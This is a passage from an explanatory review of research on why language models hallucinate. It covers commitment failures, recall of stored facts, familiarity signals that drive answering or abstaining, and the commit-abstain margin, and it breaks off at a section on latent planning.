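*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) had described the same kind of split in multiple-choice tests. If "computer" is one of the options, a model may give part of the probability to "PC", which means the same but isn't on the list, so "computer" scores lower than it should. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the split can't change which option wins if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Similarly, in the Saint Basil's example, pooling the fitting tokens can produce the right answer only if their combined probability is higher than the wrong token's.

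### How often it happens

Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, along with their base versions. The models have from 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The 3,000 questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The models used greedy decoding for all answers, and the researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination.

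They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass was at least 0.2. The last column below counts only those in which the model's first token could not begin any accepted name, as with "Mos".

| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | With a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 (6.0%) |
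| Qwen2.5, 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (8.8%) |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

(Percentages are shares of each model's wrong answers.)

Commitment failures make up 16% to 47% of wrong answers, and their share rises with model size in both families. Part of the rise occurs because other errors became rarer. In the Llama models, wrong answers with P_mass below 0.2 fell from 2,158 to 879. But the number of commitment failures also nearly doubled, from 401 to 780. The share rose with size whether Yeom and colleagues set the P_mass threshold at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

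They attribute the trend to instruction tuning rather than to size alone. Their figures for base models don't support this as far as the failure rate is concerned. The rate was 42% for the 72B Qwen base model, against 41% after instruction tuning, and 40% for the 70B Llama base model, against 47%. Among the Llama base models it rose from 18% at 1B to 40% at 70B, so most of the rise occurs without any instruction tuning. (Three of the small Qwen base models had rates of 2% or less, but they tended to start with a line break, so the first token said little about their answer.)

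Instruction tuning seems to make large models assign a higher probability to the wrong token when they start on a wrong answer. In the cases with a wrong first token, the average probability of that token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Llama models. In the base models it mostly stayed near 0.3.

### Did the model really have the answer?

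In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model began with a token that fits the right answer, then continued with something else. Suppose the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". P_mass counts all of the probability of "Adam" toward the right answer, even if the model was heading for Levine from the start. A first token like "The" is even less informative, since it counts whenever an accepted name begins with it but could begin almost anything.

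In the two largest instruction-tuned models, roughly four in five of these answers matched an accepted name for two tokens before diverging. For example, one answer was "George Washington Carver" when the correct answer was George Washington. After the first token, the models had almost no uncertainty about the second (an average entropy of 0.05 to 0.10). Yeom and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had settled on a whole phrase by then. But if that phrase was "George Washington Carver", the probability of "George" was not evidence for the president, and they acknowledge that P_mass can't distinguish between the two names.

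The grading may also have inflated this group by rejecting some right answers whose wording wasn't in the answer key, a known problem with such tests. Yeom and colleagues matched strings of text to find accepted names. If their program looked for an accepted name anywhere in the response, it would have marked "George Washington Carver" correct, so that example can't be typical of the answers it rejected. When Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) cleaned up a similar set of wrong answers in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, they discarded between 10% and 45% of them to be safe, including synonyms and near matches.

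The cases with a wrong first token avoid the Adam Levine problem, since the token the model chose doesn't fit. They make up only 2.9% to 10.2% of wrong answers. Even in these cases, a P_mass of 0.2 is weak evidence of knowledge. If a model has narrowed the answer to four cities and gives each a probability of 0.25, any wrong choice counts as a commitment failure, though the model was guessing. Yeom and colleagues found that P_mass tracked accuracy fairly closely in the smaller instruction-tuned models, with an average gap of 2 to 10 percentage points. So when P_mass is 0.3, the model should answer correctly about 30% of the time, and a wrong answer is more likely than a right one.

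Yeom and colleagues argue that the failures differ from correct answers in how the probability is spread over different names for the right answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, they compared 128 failures that had a wrong first token with 840 correct answers, all with a P_mass of at least 0.2. The most probable fitting token averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. They describe the two groups as matched, but they report in an appendix that average P_mass was also about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct answers. The model put about three times as much total probability on the right answer in the cases it got right, so splitting between names explains hardly any of the gap.

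The Saint Basil's Cathedral example is therefore unusual for large chatbots. In the median failure of this kind, the wrong token alone had 1.65 times the probability of all the fitting tokens together in the 72B Qwen model, and 1.45 times in the 70B Llama model. Yeom and colleagues also tried a decoding rule that groups tokens with the same meaning before choosing. It recovered 1.8% of these failures in the Qwen model (about two questions out of 3,000) and 2.4% in the Llama model (about four). In the base versions, it recovered 6.7% and 5.7% respectively.

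It is unclear whether any of this carries over to full sentences. Yeom and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500 questions in complete sentences and measured P_mass at the point where the answer appeared. Their main text reports an average of 0.77 for the wrong answers, which would mean that the right answer was nearly always available. An appendix on the same experiment contradicts this, reporting that P_mass stayed near zero throughout the wrong answers, which would mean that the right answer was almost never available.

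### One prompt, two outcomes

Repeated sampling is another way to check whether a model could have given the right answer. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, gave 61 prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and sampled 20 continuations of each at a temperature of 0.7. A program sorted the continuations into right, wrong and other by looking for certain words. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two right and at least two wrong continuations. For example, it continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly three times, with Naypyidaw, and wrongly 17 times, with answers such as Yangon.

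Akarlar concludes that the model had the relevant knowledge and answered wrongly by chance. This fits the Myanmar example well. But in the paper's full list of results, only four of the 27 prompts ask for a fact of this kind, and all four are about capitals. Twelve contain a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", which a correct continuation has to reject. Eight are about invented things, such as the "Krasnov Effect", so there is nothing to know about them. Of the other three, two are sums and one is about a popular misconception.

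Akarlar also compared the model's probabilities in right and wrong runs, token by token. They were identical before the first sampled token and usually far apart immediately after it. The initial match was guaranteed, because the same model computes the same probabilities from the same prompt, and Akarlar treats it as a check on the method. After one token the texts can differ, so the probabilities can too. Akarlar acknowledges that the experiment measures the consequences of the split between right and wrong runs, not its cause. Ordinary autoregressive generation would produce this early jump whenever the first token reveals the answer.

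The causal evidence comes from activation patching. Akarlar replaced one hidden state in a wrong run, just after the first token, with the state from a right run of the same prompt. The reverse experiment put a state from a wrong run into a right one. At each layer, Akarlar ran three trials on each of eight prompts, or 24 trials in each direction. Akarlar measured the rate without patching in 48 fresh runs.

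| Experiment | Best layer | Average over 28 layers | Same outcome without patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong run ends right | 33.3% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| Right run ends wrong | 87.5% | 68.5% | not reported |

Akarlar interprets hallucination as something like a basin that a model falls into easily and has trouble leaving. The table omits the model's accuracy without a patch, which was only 10.4% when Akarlar sampled the prompts afresh. Most of the other runs were presumably wrong, though the program couldn't classify some of them. The low baseline matters because if a patch merely disturbs a run and the model then finishes as it usually does, most runs would end wrong whichever state Akarlar had inserted. "Corrupting" would then look easy and "correcting" hard.

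Akarlar ran two controls for the correcting direction, one with a state from a different prompt and one with a state from another wrong run. Each gave 12.5% right answers. The corrupting direction had no control, which could have put a state from one right run into another right run and counted how many went wrong. Until someone does this, the low base rate of right answers could explain much of the asymmetry. The corruption rate was also above 50% at every layer, and between 58% and 67% at every step Akarlar tried at layer 20, as you'd expect if the content of the patch made little difference.

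The 10.4% looks too low. In the first part of the study, the same model answered correctly in 175 of 540 runs on the 27 prompts, or 32%. Even on the eight prompts with the fewest right answers, it averaged 16%. If the model's usual success rate on the patched prompts was near 32%, the best correction rate, 33.3%, was no improvement.

The results are also very noisy. One condition, patching a wrong run at layer 20 just after the first token, appears in four places in the paper with success rates of 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%, or between three and eight successes out of 24. The highest of these rates equals the rate from patching four steps in a row, yet Akarlar cites the rise from 12.5% with one patch to 33.3% with four as evidence that correction takes a sustained effort. Akarlar calls the results for the best layers exploratory and suggests at least 100 trials per condition.

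A probe of the hidden state at the end of the prompt gave a more robust result, with a correlation of 0.78 between its predictions and how often the model went wrong. But the correlation was not significant within the three largest categories of prompt, so the probe may have learned little more than to distinguish categories, such as questions about capitals and questions about invented treaties.

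### Confident errors on facts the model can produce

P_mass describes a single prompt, so it can also understate what a model has learned. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues looked for questions that a model reliably answers correctly after one introduction but wrongly after another. They used Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

Simhi and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact only if its answer matches the answer key in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Each attempt follows three worked examples. They then ask the same question after a different introduction, with one worked example. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In another, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test that they only need to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. If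 the model now gives a wrong answer under greedy decoding, it has made an error on a fact that it can produce.

The researchers measured the models' confidence in these wrong answers in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and the spread of meanings across several sampled answers. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the confident side of the threshold.

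In one of the Mistral tests, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. This agrees with what Yeom and colleagues found about instruction tuning and wrong tokens. It also shows that P_mass can miss cases where the right answer was available. If a wrong token has a probability of 0.9, all the fitting tokens together have at most 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.2, even though the model had just given the right answer six times out of six.

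These confident errors fell on the same questions more often than chance would explain, so something about particular questions makes a model confidently wrong once the setting changes. For Llama on TriviaQA, the confident errors after the child's introduction and those after Alice and Bob overlapped by 27% (the errors common to both, divided by all the errors in either). Random selections of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%.

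*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to more ordinary prompts. Between 3% and 14% of the answers that had been right six times became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it wrote "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Some of these changes may be due to the number of worked examples, which fell from three to one with every new introduction.

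They also tested whether the lost answers were still inside the models. They computed the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers, and added it to the models' hidden states during answering. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on facts the models could produce, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the models had answered wrong in all six attempts. The gap supports the distinction between lost and missing answers, although the method did not recover most of the supposedly lost ones.

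### Stored, but not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measured how common lost answers are in much larger models. The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses to each question. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

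To check whether a model has stored, or encoded, this fact, they give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, stopping just before Paterson's name. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses are right in either form. For the fact to count as known, the model must answer four differently worded questions without the passage and get more than half of its responses right on each. The answer to two of the questions is the bassist, and the answer to the other two is the band.

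GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without written reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. When they could reason first, they still failed on 11% to 12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, but at most 20% of those not encoded. The questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps the model recall a fact it has already stored.

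The gap between encoded and known facts depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, but as known only after four out of four. A model with a 92% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would pass all four only 72% of the time. The passage could also help a model work out an answer it hadn't memorised, although Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out facts that were easy to guess.

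These objections apply less to comparisons between groups of facts, because the same definitions are used for each group. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones, but had much more difficulty recalling them. It had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages, and could directly recall 84.6% of those it had encoded. For the least visited fifth, the figures were 94.5% and 63.3%.

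The direction of the question also affected recall. Wikipedia mentions the band before the bassist. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when it reversed that order. On multiple-choice questions, the reversed order was no harder for any of the models and was easier for nine of them. So a model may fail to produce an answer that it can pick from a list.

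These results offer a simpler explanation for why commitment failures rise with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% in the 1B model to 23% in the 27B model, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common. A small model gets most questions wrong because it never stored the answer. A larger model has stored far more, so a greater share of its errors concern facts it has partly learned, where it gives the right answer some probability.

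### Can another attempt recover the answer?

If a model gives a wrong answer when the right one was available, sampling again, rewording the question or changing the decoding rule should sometimes produce the right one. If the model never stored the fact, these changes should help only by luck.

Sampling again seems to produce a right answer less often than the results of Yeom and colleagues might suggest. A P_mass of 0.2 means that at a temperature of 1, at least one run in five would begin with a fitting token, and they found a P_mass of at least 0.2 in 27% of the wrong answers from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that for each model and set of questions, fewer than 6% of the questions got both right and wrong answers in six attempts. The same Llama model gave the right answer at least once for only 7% to 10% of the questions that it didn't get right every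 time. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differed and *HACK* used a temperature of 0.5, which makes less probable answers rarer. But it suggests that many of the fitting first tokens would not have led to a right answer.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a probe to judge from a model's hidden states whether a proposed answer was correct. For an average of 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to supply the right answer, so this shows that the model could recognise it, much like the multiple-choice results for reversed questions. Resampling would not have recovered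 these answers in practice.

When a right answer does turn up among the samples, something still has to pick it out. Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of choosing:

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest total probability | 22.3% |
| Sample that the probe ranked highest | 23.7% |
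| A perfect judge of the samples | 44.3% |

The third row shows the remedy that the Ilse Marden example suggests, choosing the most probable complete answer instead of the most probable first token. It gained about one percentage point, so greedy decoding's failure to look ahead accounts for few of the errors on these questions. The last row shows that the samples included a right answer for more than twice as many questions as greedy decoding got right. Some of those would be lucky guesses, because a model given 1,000 attempts at naming a record label can hit on the right one without having stored it.

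A majority vote helps little for a similar reason. In the median failure with a wrong first token, the wrong token is more probable than all the fitting tokens combined, so more samples only make the wrong answer more likely to win. Grouping tokens by meaning fails in the same cases.

Rewording questions has had mixed results. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational ones, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests across the 13 models. But these tests compared overall success rates, which would not change if a new wording corrected some answers and spoiled just as many others. The experiments in *HACK* started only from answers that were already right, so they could detect new errors but not corrections.

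The Wikipedia passage had a much larger effect than a change of wording. It recreates the context in which the fact probably first appeared in training, and with it GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced nearly all the answers. Researchers could use the same method to sort the failures that Yeom and colleagues found, by taking the questions where the model's first token was wrong but P_mass was at least 0.2 and putting each one after a passage that leads up to the answer. The model should then usually answer correctly if the fact was stored but not retrieved, and still get many questions wrong if it was choosing between a few plausible candidates.

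## Deciding to answer before the fact is found

Failed recall does not fully explain a false answer, because a model that cannot recall a fact could still write "I don't know". One proposal is that a model computes whether to answer partly separately from the answer itself. Suppose a user asks where a fairly well-known chemist studied. The familiar name could make the model likely to answer even though it fails to recall the university. The model would then name a university anyway, because the failed recall does little to make "I don't know" more likely.

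If the two processes are separate, models should also sometimes make the opposite mistake and abstain on questions they could answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact* (2025) describes such a case. Models often chose "Unknown" when researchers added it as an option, and the rate changed by at most 6.2 percentage points when the option read "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead. When the researchers removed the option, the models answered 52.5% to 83.4% of the same questions correctly. Guessing between true and false would give about 50%, so the lowest figure doesn't show that the models knew the answers, but the highest suggests that the extra option had displaced many correct answers.

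### Not answering as the default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the two processes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates the original but has parts that are easier to interpret. These parts are 30 million features, each active on a particular kind of text, such as mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features raise or lower one another's activity and the probability of the next token. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by strengthening or weakening the same features in the original model.

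One of the test names, Michael Batkin, was invented. When given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, the model continued with "Pickleball". When asked about his sport in the chat format, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

The graph for the first token of the apology contains two competing paths. In one, features related to sport make the model more likely to name some sport. In the other, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that are active across chat conversations activate this group directly, so the model seems to abstain by default in chat. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

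When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him override this default by activating "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The Jordan features also raise the probability of "Basketball" by a separate path, and the general sport features raise it further. Recognising the name therefore both suppresses the "can't answer" group and helps produce the answer, and the suppression can succeed even when the model fails to find the answer.

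### A familiar name and the wrong paper

Lindsey and colleagues then examined a false answer that the model gave without any intervention. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, the model declined to name one.

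Batson's name left the "known answer" features inactive. Karpathy's name activated several of them, though more weakly than Jordan's had, and they reduced the activity of the "can't answer" features. The researchers changed these features in both directions:

| Question about | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | "Known answer" features strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
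| Jordan | "Known answer" features weakened | Sometimes a word like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan | "Unfamiliar name" features strengthened | No abstention |
| Batson | "Known answer" features strengthened | A false answer |
| Karpathy | "Known answer" features weakened a lot | Eventually an abstention |

The last row is the best evidence that familiarity with the name helped to produce the false answer. It doesn't show whether the model had stored the title of any paper Karpathy wrote. The passage test that Calderon and colleagues used could settle this.

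Choosing a famous paper is typical of wrong answers. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer, such as a better-known film director.

The third row did not fit the hypothesis, and most of the other changes had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model picked up some information about Karpathy and missed the rest. They leave open whether the "known answer" features reflect anything about what the model has stored, or just a guess based on how familiar the name is.

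### Signals for known and unknown names

Lindsey and colleagues built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the names in between.

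They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. At the last token of each name, they looked for directions that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. The directions that best separated the two were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One unknown-name direction was active on "Michael Joordan", with an extra "o", and on the non-existent film "20 Angry Men", while the matching known-name direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

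To test whether these directions affect the model's answers, the researchers added a large multiple of a direction to the model's hidden states, a technique known as steering. On 100 questions about unknown names, steering with the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time. Steering with the "known" direction reduced abstentions slightly, and in one example the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, abstentions fell sharply.

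Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, which was not trained to abstain. Instruction tuning may therefore have linked abstention to a familiarity signal that the model had already learned in pretraining.

The signal also seems to affect recall. Certain attention heads fetch facts from the position of the name. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and steering with the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to a known name. So deciding whether to answer and recalling the fact are only partly separate, since a signal that makes an answer less likely can also make it harder to retrieve.

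### Do models use these signals?

Ferrando and colleagues steered with a vector about twice as long as the whole hidden state. A push that large could change the output through routes that play no part in the model's normal behaviour. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the effect in Gemma 2 2B, where steering raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. When they then set the "unknown" signal at the name to a value near the top of its natural range, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. It rose by 12 points when they set the signal to the much higher value that steering produces.

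In another test, which paired questions about known names with similar questions about unknown names, Gemma abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the value of the "unknown" signal from each unknown name to its known partner reproduced about 12% of that gap, and this effect could be due to chance.

These results count against the single directions that Ferrando and colleagues isolated, but they are less damaging to the general idea. Che and Li repeated the swap with a broader signal, the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown names:

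| Model | Share of the gap reproduced by inserting the "unknown" value | Share of the gap eliminated by inserting the "known" value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, adding a natural amount of the unfamiliarity signal is almost enough to produce the abstentions. Removing it from unknown names changes little, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information or compensate for the loss. In Gemma, removing the signal has a larger effect, but adding it is not enough to produce abstentions. The signal is probably spread over many directions and positions, and it differs between models.

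Other steering results have the same limitation. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering unknown and invented names towards "familiar" cut refusals from 72.6% to zero. In Polish, random steering of the same size never produced a refusal and wrecked the text instead, so size alone doesn't explain the effect. But the experiment doesn't establish how much the model relies on the signal at its usual strength.

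A signal can also be accurate and have no useful effect. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates real entities from fake ones but lowers the scores of tokens that begin a refusal. Given the question "Capital of Norlandia?", the hidden state at layer 25 gave "Nor", the start of the invented name, a probability of about 99%. Removing the detection signal left that prediction essentially unchanged.

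Some evidence points to a general abstention signal that does not depend on the subject of the question. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. For each reason, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one slot. One pair asked who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, and who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. They then steered Qwen3-4B with the average difference in hidden states between the paired prompts.

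Steering in the middle layers raised or lowered abstention for all three reasons, and a direction computed for one reason also affected the others. The results were nearly the same whether or not the model reasoned in writing first. If a direction derived from harmful requests also changes how often a model abstains on fictional novels, part of that direction probably concerns whether to answer at all. This evidence also comes from steering, so Che and Li's caution applies.

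How often a model invents an answer also varies with the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on invented subjects and 15 kinds of fact, or relations. For some relations, a single linear formula converts the hidden state for a subject fairly accurately into the one for the answer. The better such a formula fitted a relation, the more often models invented an answer, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The formula gives an output for any name, real or invented, which may be why models do not always abstain when a name is unfamiliar.

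### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the tendency to answer without reference to names. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and counted all other tokens as the start of an answer. For a prompt x, the commit-abstain margin is

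Δ(x) = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token)

The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the Ilse Marden example, "From" has a probability of 0.6 and "I" has 0.4, so the margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A positive margin means greedy decoding begins an answer. A margin of 3 would make the answering token about 20 times as probable as the abstaining one. The margin depends only on the first token, but its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

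The researchers tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, some answerable and some not. They measured how well the margin separates the two groups using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

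| Benchmark | Why some questions are unanswerable | AUROC | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows, as with unsolved problems or future events | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage does not contain the answer | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A document needed for one step is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| Average | | 0.811 | 27% | 29% |

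(Figures are averages over the ten models.)

The margin clearly helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment and describe it as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. But the models also leaned towards abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions, a figure that should be low if they were simply too inclined to answer. The results look more like those of an imperfect signal with a cut-off that suits some kinds of question better than others.

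### Early pushes and late corrections

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that determine the margin. Every attention head, and every feed-forward block that processes a position on its own, adds a vector to the hidden state. The margin is therefore approximately a sum with one term per component, plus a remainder:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

The researchers gave each of the most promising components a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. One round of training also pushed every dial up, and another pushed every dial down. The components that resisted one of these pushes form what they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit. It contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components, and these alone gave the margin the right sign in 88.4% of cases.

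The running total of contributions, from the bottom layer to the top, moved towards an answer through about the first 80% of the layers, whether the model ended up answering or abstaining. When the model correctly abstained, the total then dropped sharply. When it answered an unanswerable question, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way up, then dropped too late. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as an early push to answer, followed by a correction that is often too weak.

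"Early" here refers to the lower layers within a single run, before the model has written any token, so snowballing plays no part.

Tripling the output of the components that Nguyen and colleagues label abstention-promoting cut the share of unanswerable questions that got an answer from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that did not get one from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying these components a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers, while amplifying the commitment-promoting ones nearly eliminated needless abstentions. Nguyen and colleagues infer from this that the abstention signal is inherently weak. A simpler possibility is that extreme amplification just scrambles the hidden state. Because only 17 tokens count as abstaining, the top token would then almost always count as an answer.

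The labels are doubtful too. The method labels a component commitment-promoting if it adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that always pushed towards abstention, but pushed harder when a question had no answer, would also get this label. This could explain why switching off components with this label mostly made the models answer more, a result Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. In that test, 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and 3.4% flipped the other way.

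It is also unclear how many of the unsupported commitments are hallucinations. In one of the two case studies, the question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B replied, with a margin of 7.94, that data sharing and patient engagement can, which is a reasonable opinion on an open question. In the other, the question wrongly implies that many of a party's key figures returned to the Scottish Parliament. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which is close to what the passage states.

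Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results do not cover cases like Karpathy's.

### Half-familiar names and early warnings

If a familiar name suppresses abstention, a model should hallucinate more often about half-familiar names than about unknown ones. Half-familiar names appear often enough in the training text to count as familiar, but the model can recall few facts about them. It would likely abstain on a name absent from that text and answer correctly about a very famous one.

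The results at both ends of this range are as expected. In one test in *HalluLens* (2025), Llama-3.1-405B accepted only 2.28% of made-up entities as real. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when at least one was in the top 1% by fame. At one GPT setting, the error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%.

There is less evidence about names that are only partly familiar to a model, partly because Ferrando and colleagues discarded them. An overall peak in errors on these names would be weak support for the mechanism, since a model might simply attempt more questions about people it has some information on. A better test would use only questions that a model cannot answer even with hints, and sort them by how familiar the name is. If the mechanism is right, false answers should become more common as familiarity rises, even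 though the model is no better able to answer correctly.

The mechanism also implies that it should be possible to detect an unsupported answer from a model's internal signals before the model writes it. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction, active just before the answer, that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732 in an earlier Gemma model. Asking a model directly may work less well. When they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "Yes", even for names it had got entirely wrong.

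Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of their circuit's components. Its decisions about whether to answer were correct in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Training on the same number of components from outside the circuit gave almost no improvement. The gain was largest on KUQ, where accuracy rose from 70.7% to 92.3%. But KUQ's questions about unsolved problems and future events may be easy to recognise by type, so the KUQ result may overstate how well the classifier would detect a missing fact.

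*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. A warning system based on these states should work best on names like Batkin's, where the model has nothing to recall. It could easily miss the Karpathy error, because the model had learned both his field and the famous paper and got only the link between them wrong.

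## Whether models plan the rest of the sentence

Nguyen and colleagues measured whether a model's first token begins an answer or an abstention. In a full sentence, the answer often comes several words later. Suppose a model begins a reply about the invented painter Ilse Marden with "Marden studied painting in". Nearly every text with this opening continues with the name of a place. If the model has no place stored, it must make one up or continue in a way that few writers would, such as "a city I can't name".

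According to the planning account of hallucination, models get into this position because they don't look ahead. A model that looked ahead and found no city could have written "I don't know where Marden studied".

If limited planning explains hallucination, models must write the opening of a sentence without representing the words to come, and this must cause them to produce false statements. The second claim is doubtful even if the first is true. A person who writes "Marden studied painting in" almost always knows the city, so a model trained on such text learns to write the opening whether or not it has stored the city. Looking ahead would help only if the model had also learned to change the opening when it finds no city.

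### What counts as planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examines latent planning, in which a model's plan exists only in its hidden states, unlike the plan that a reasoning model writes out before its answer.

- Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of a later word, and this representation causes the model to write that word at least two tokens further on.
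- Backward planning: the same representation also causes the model to choose the words in between so that the later word fits.

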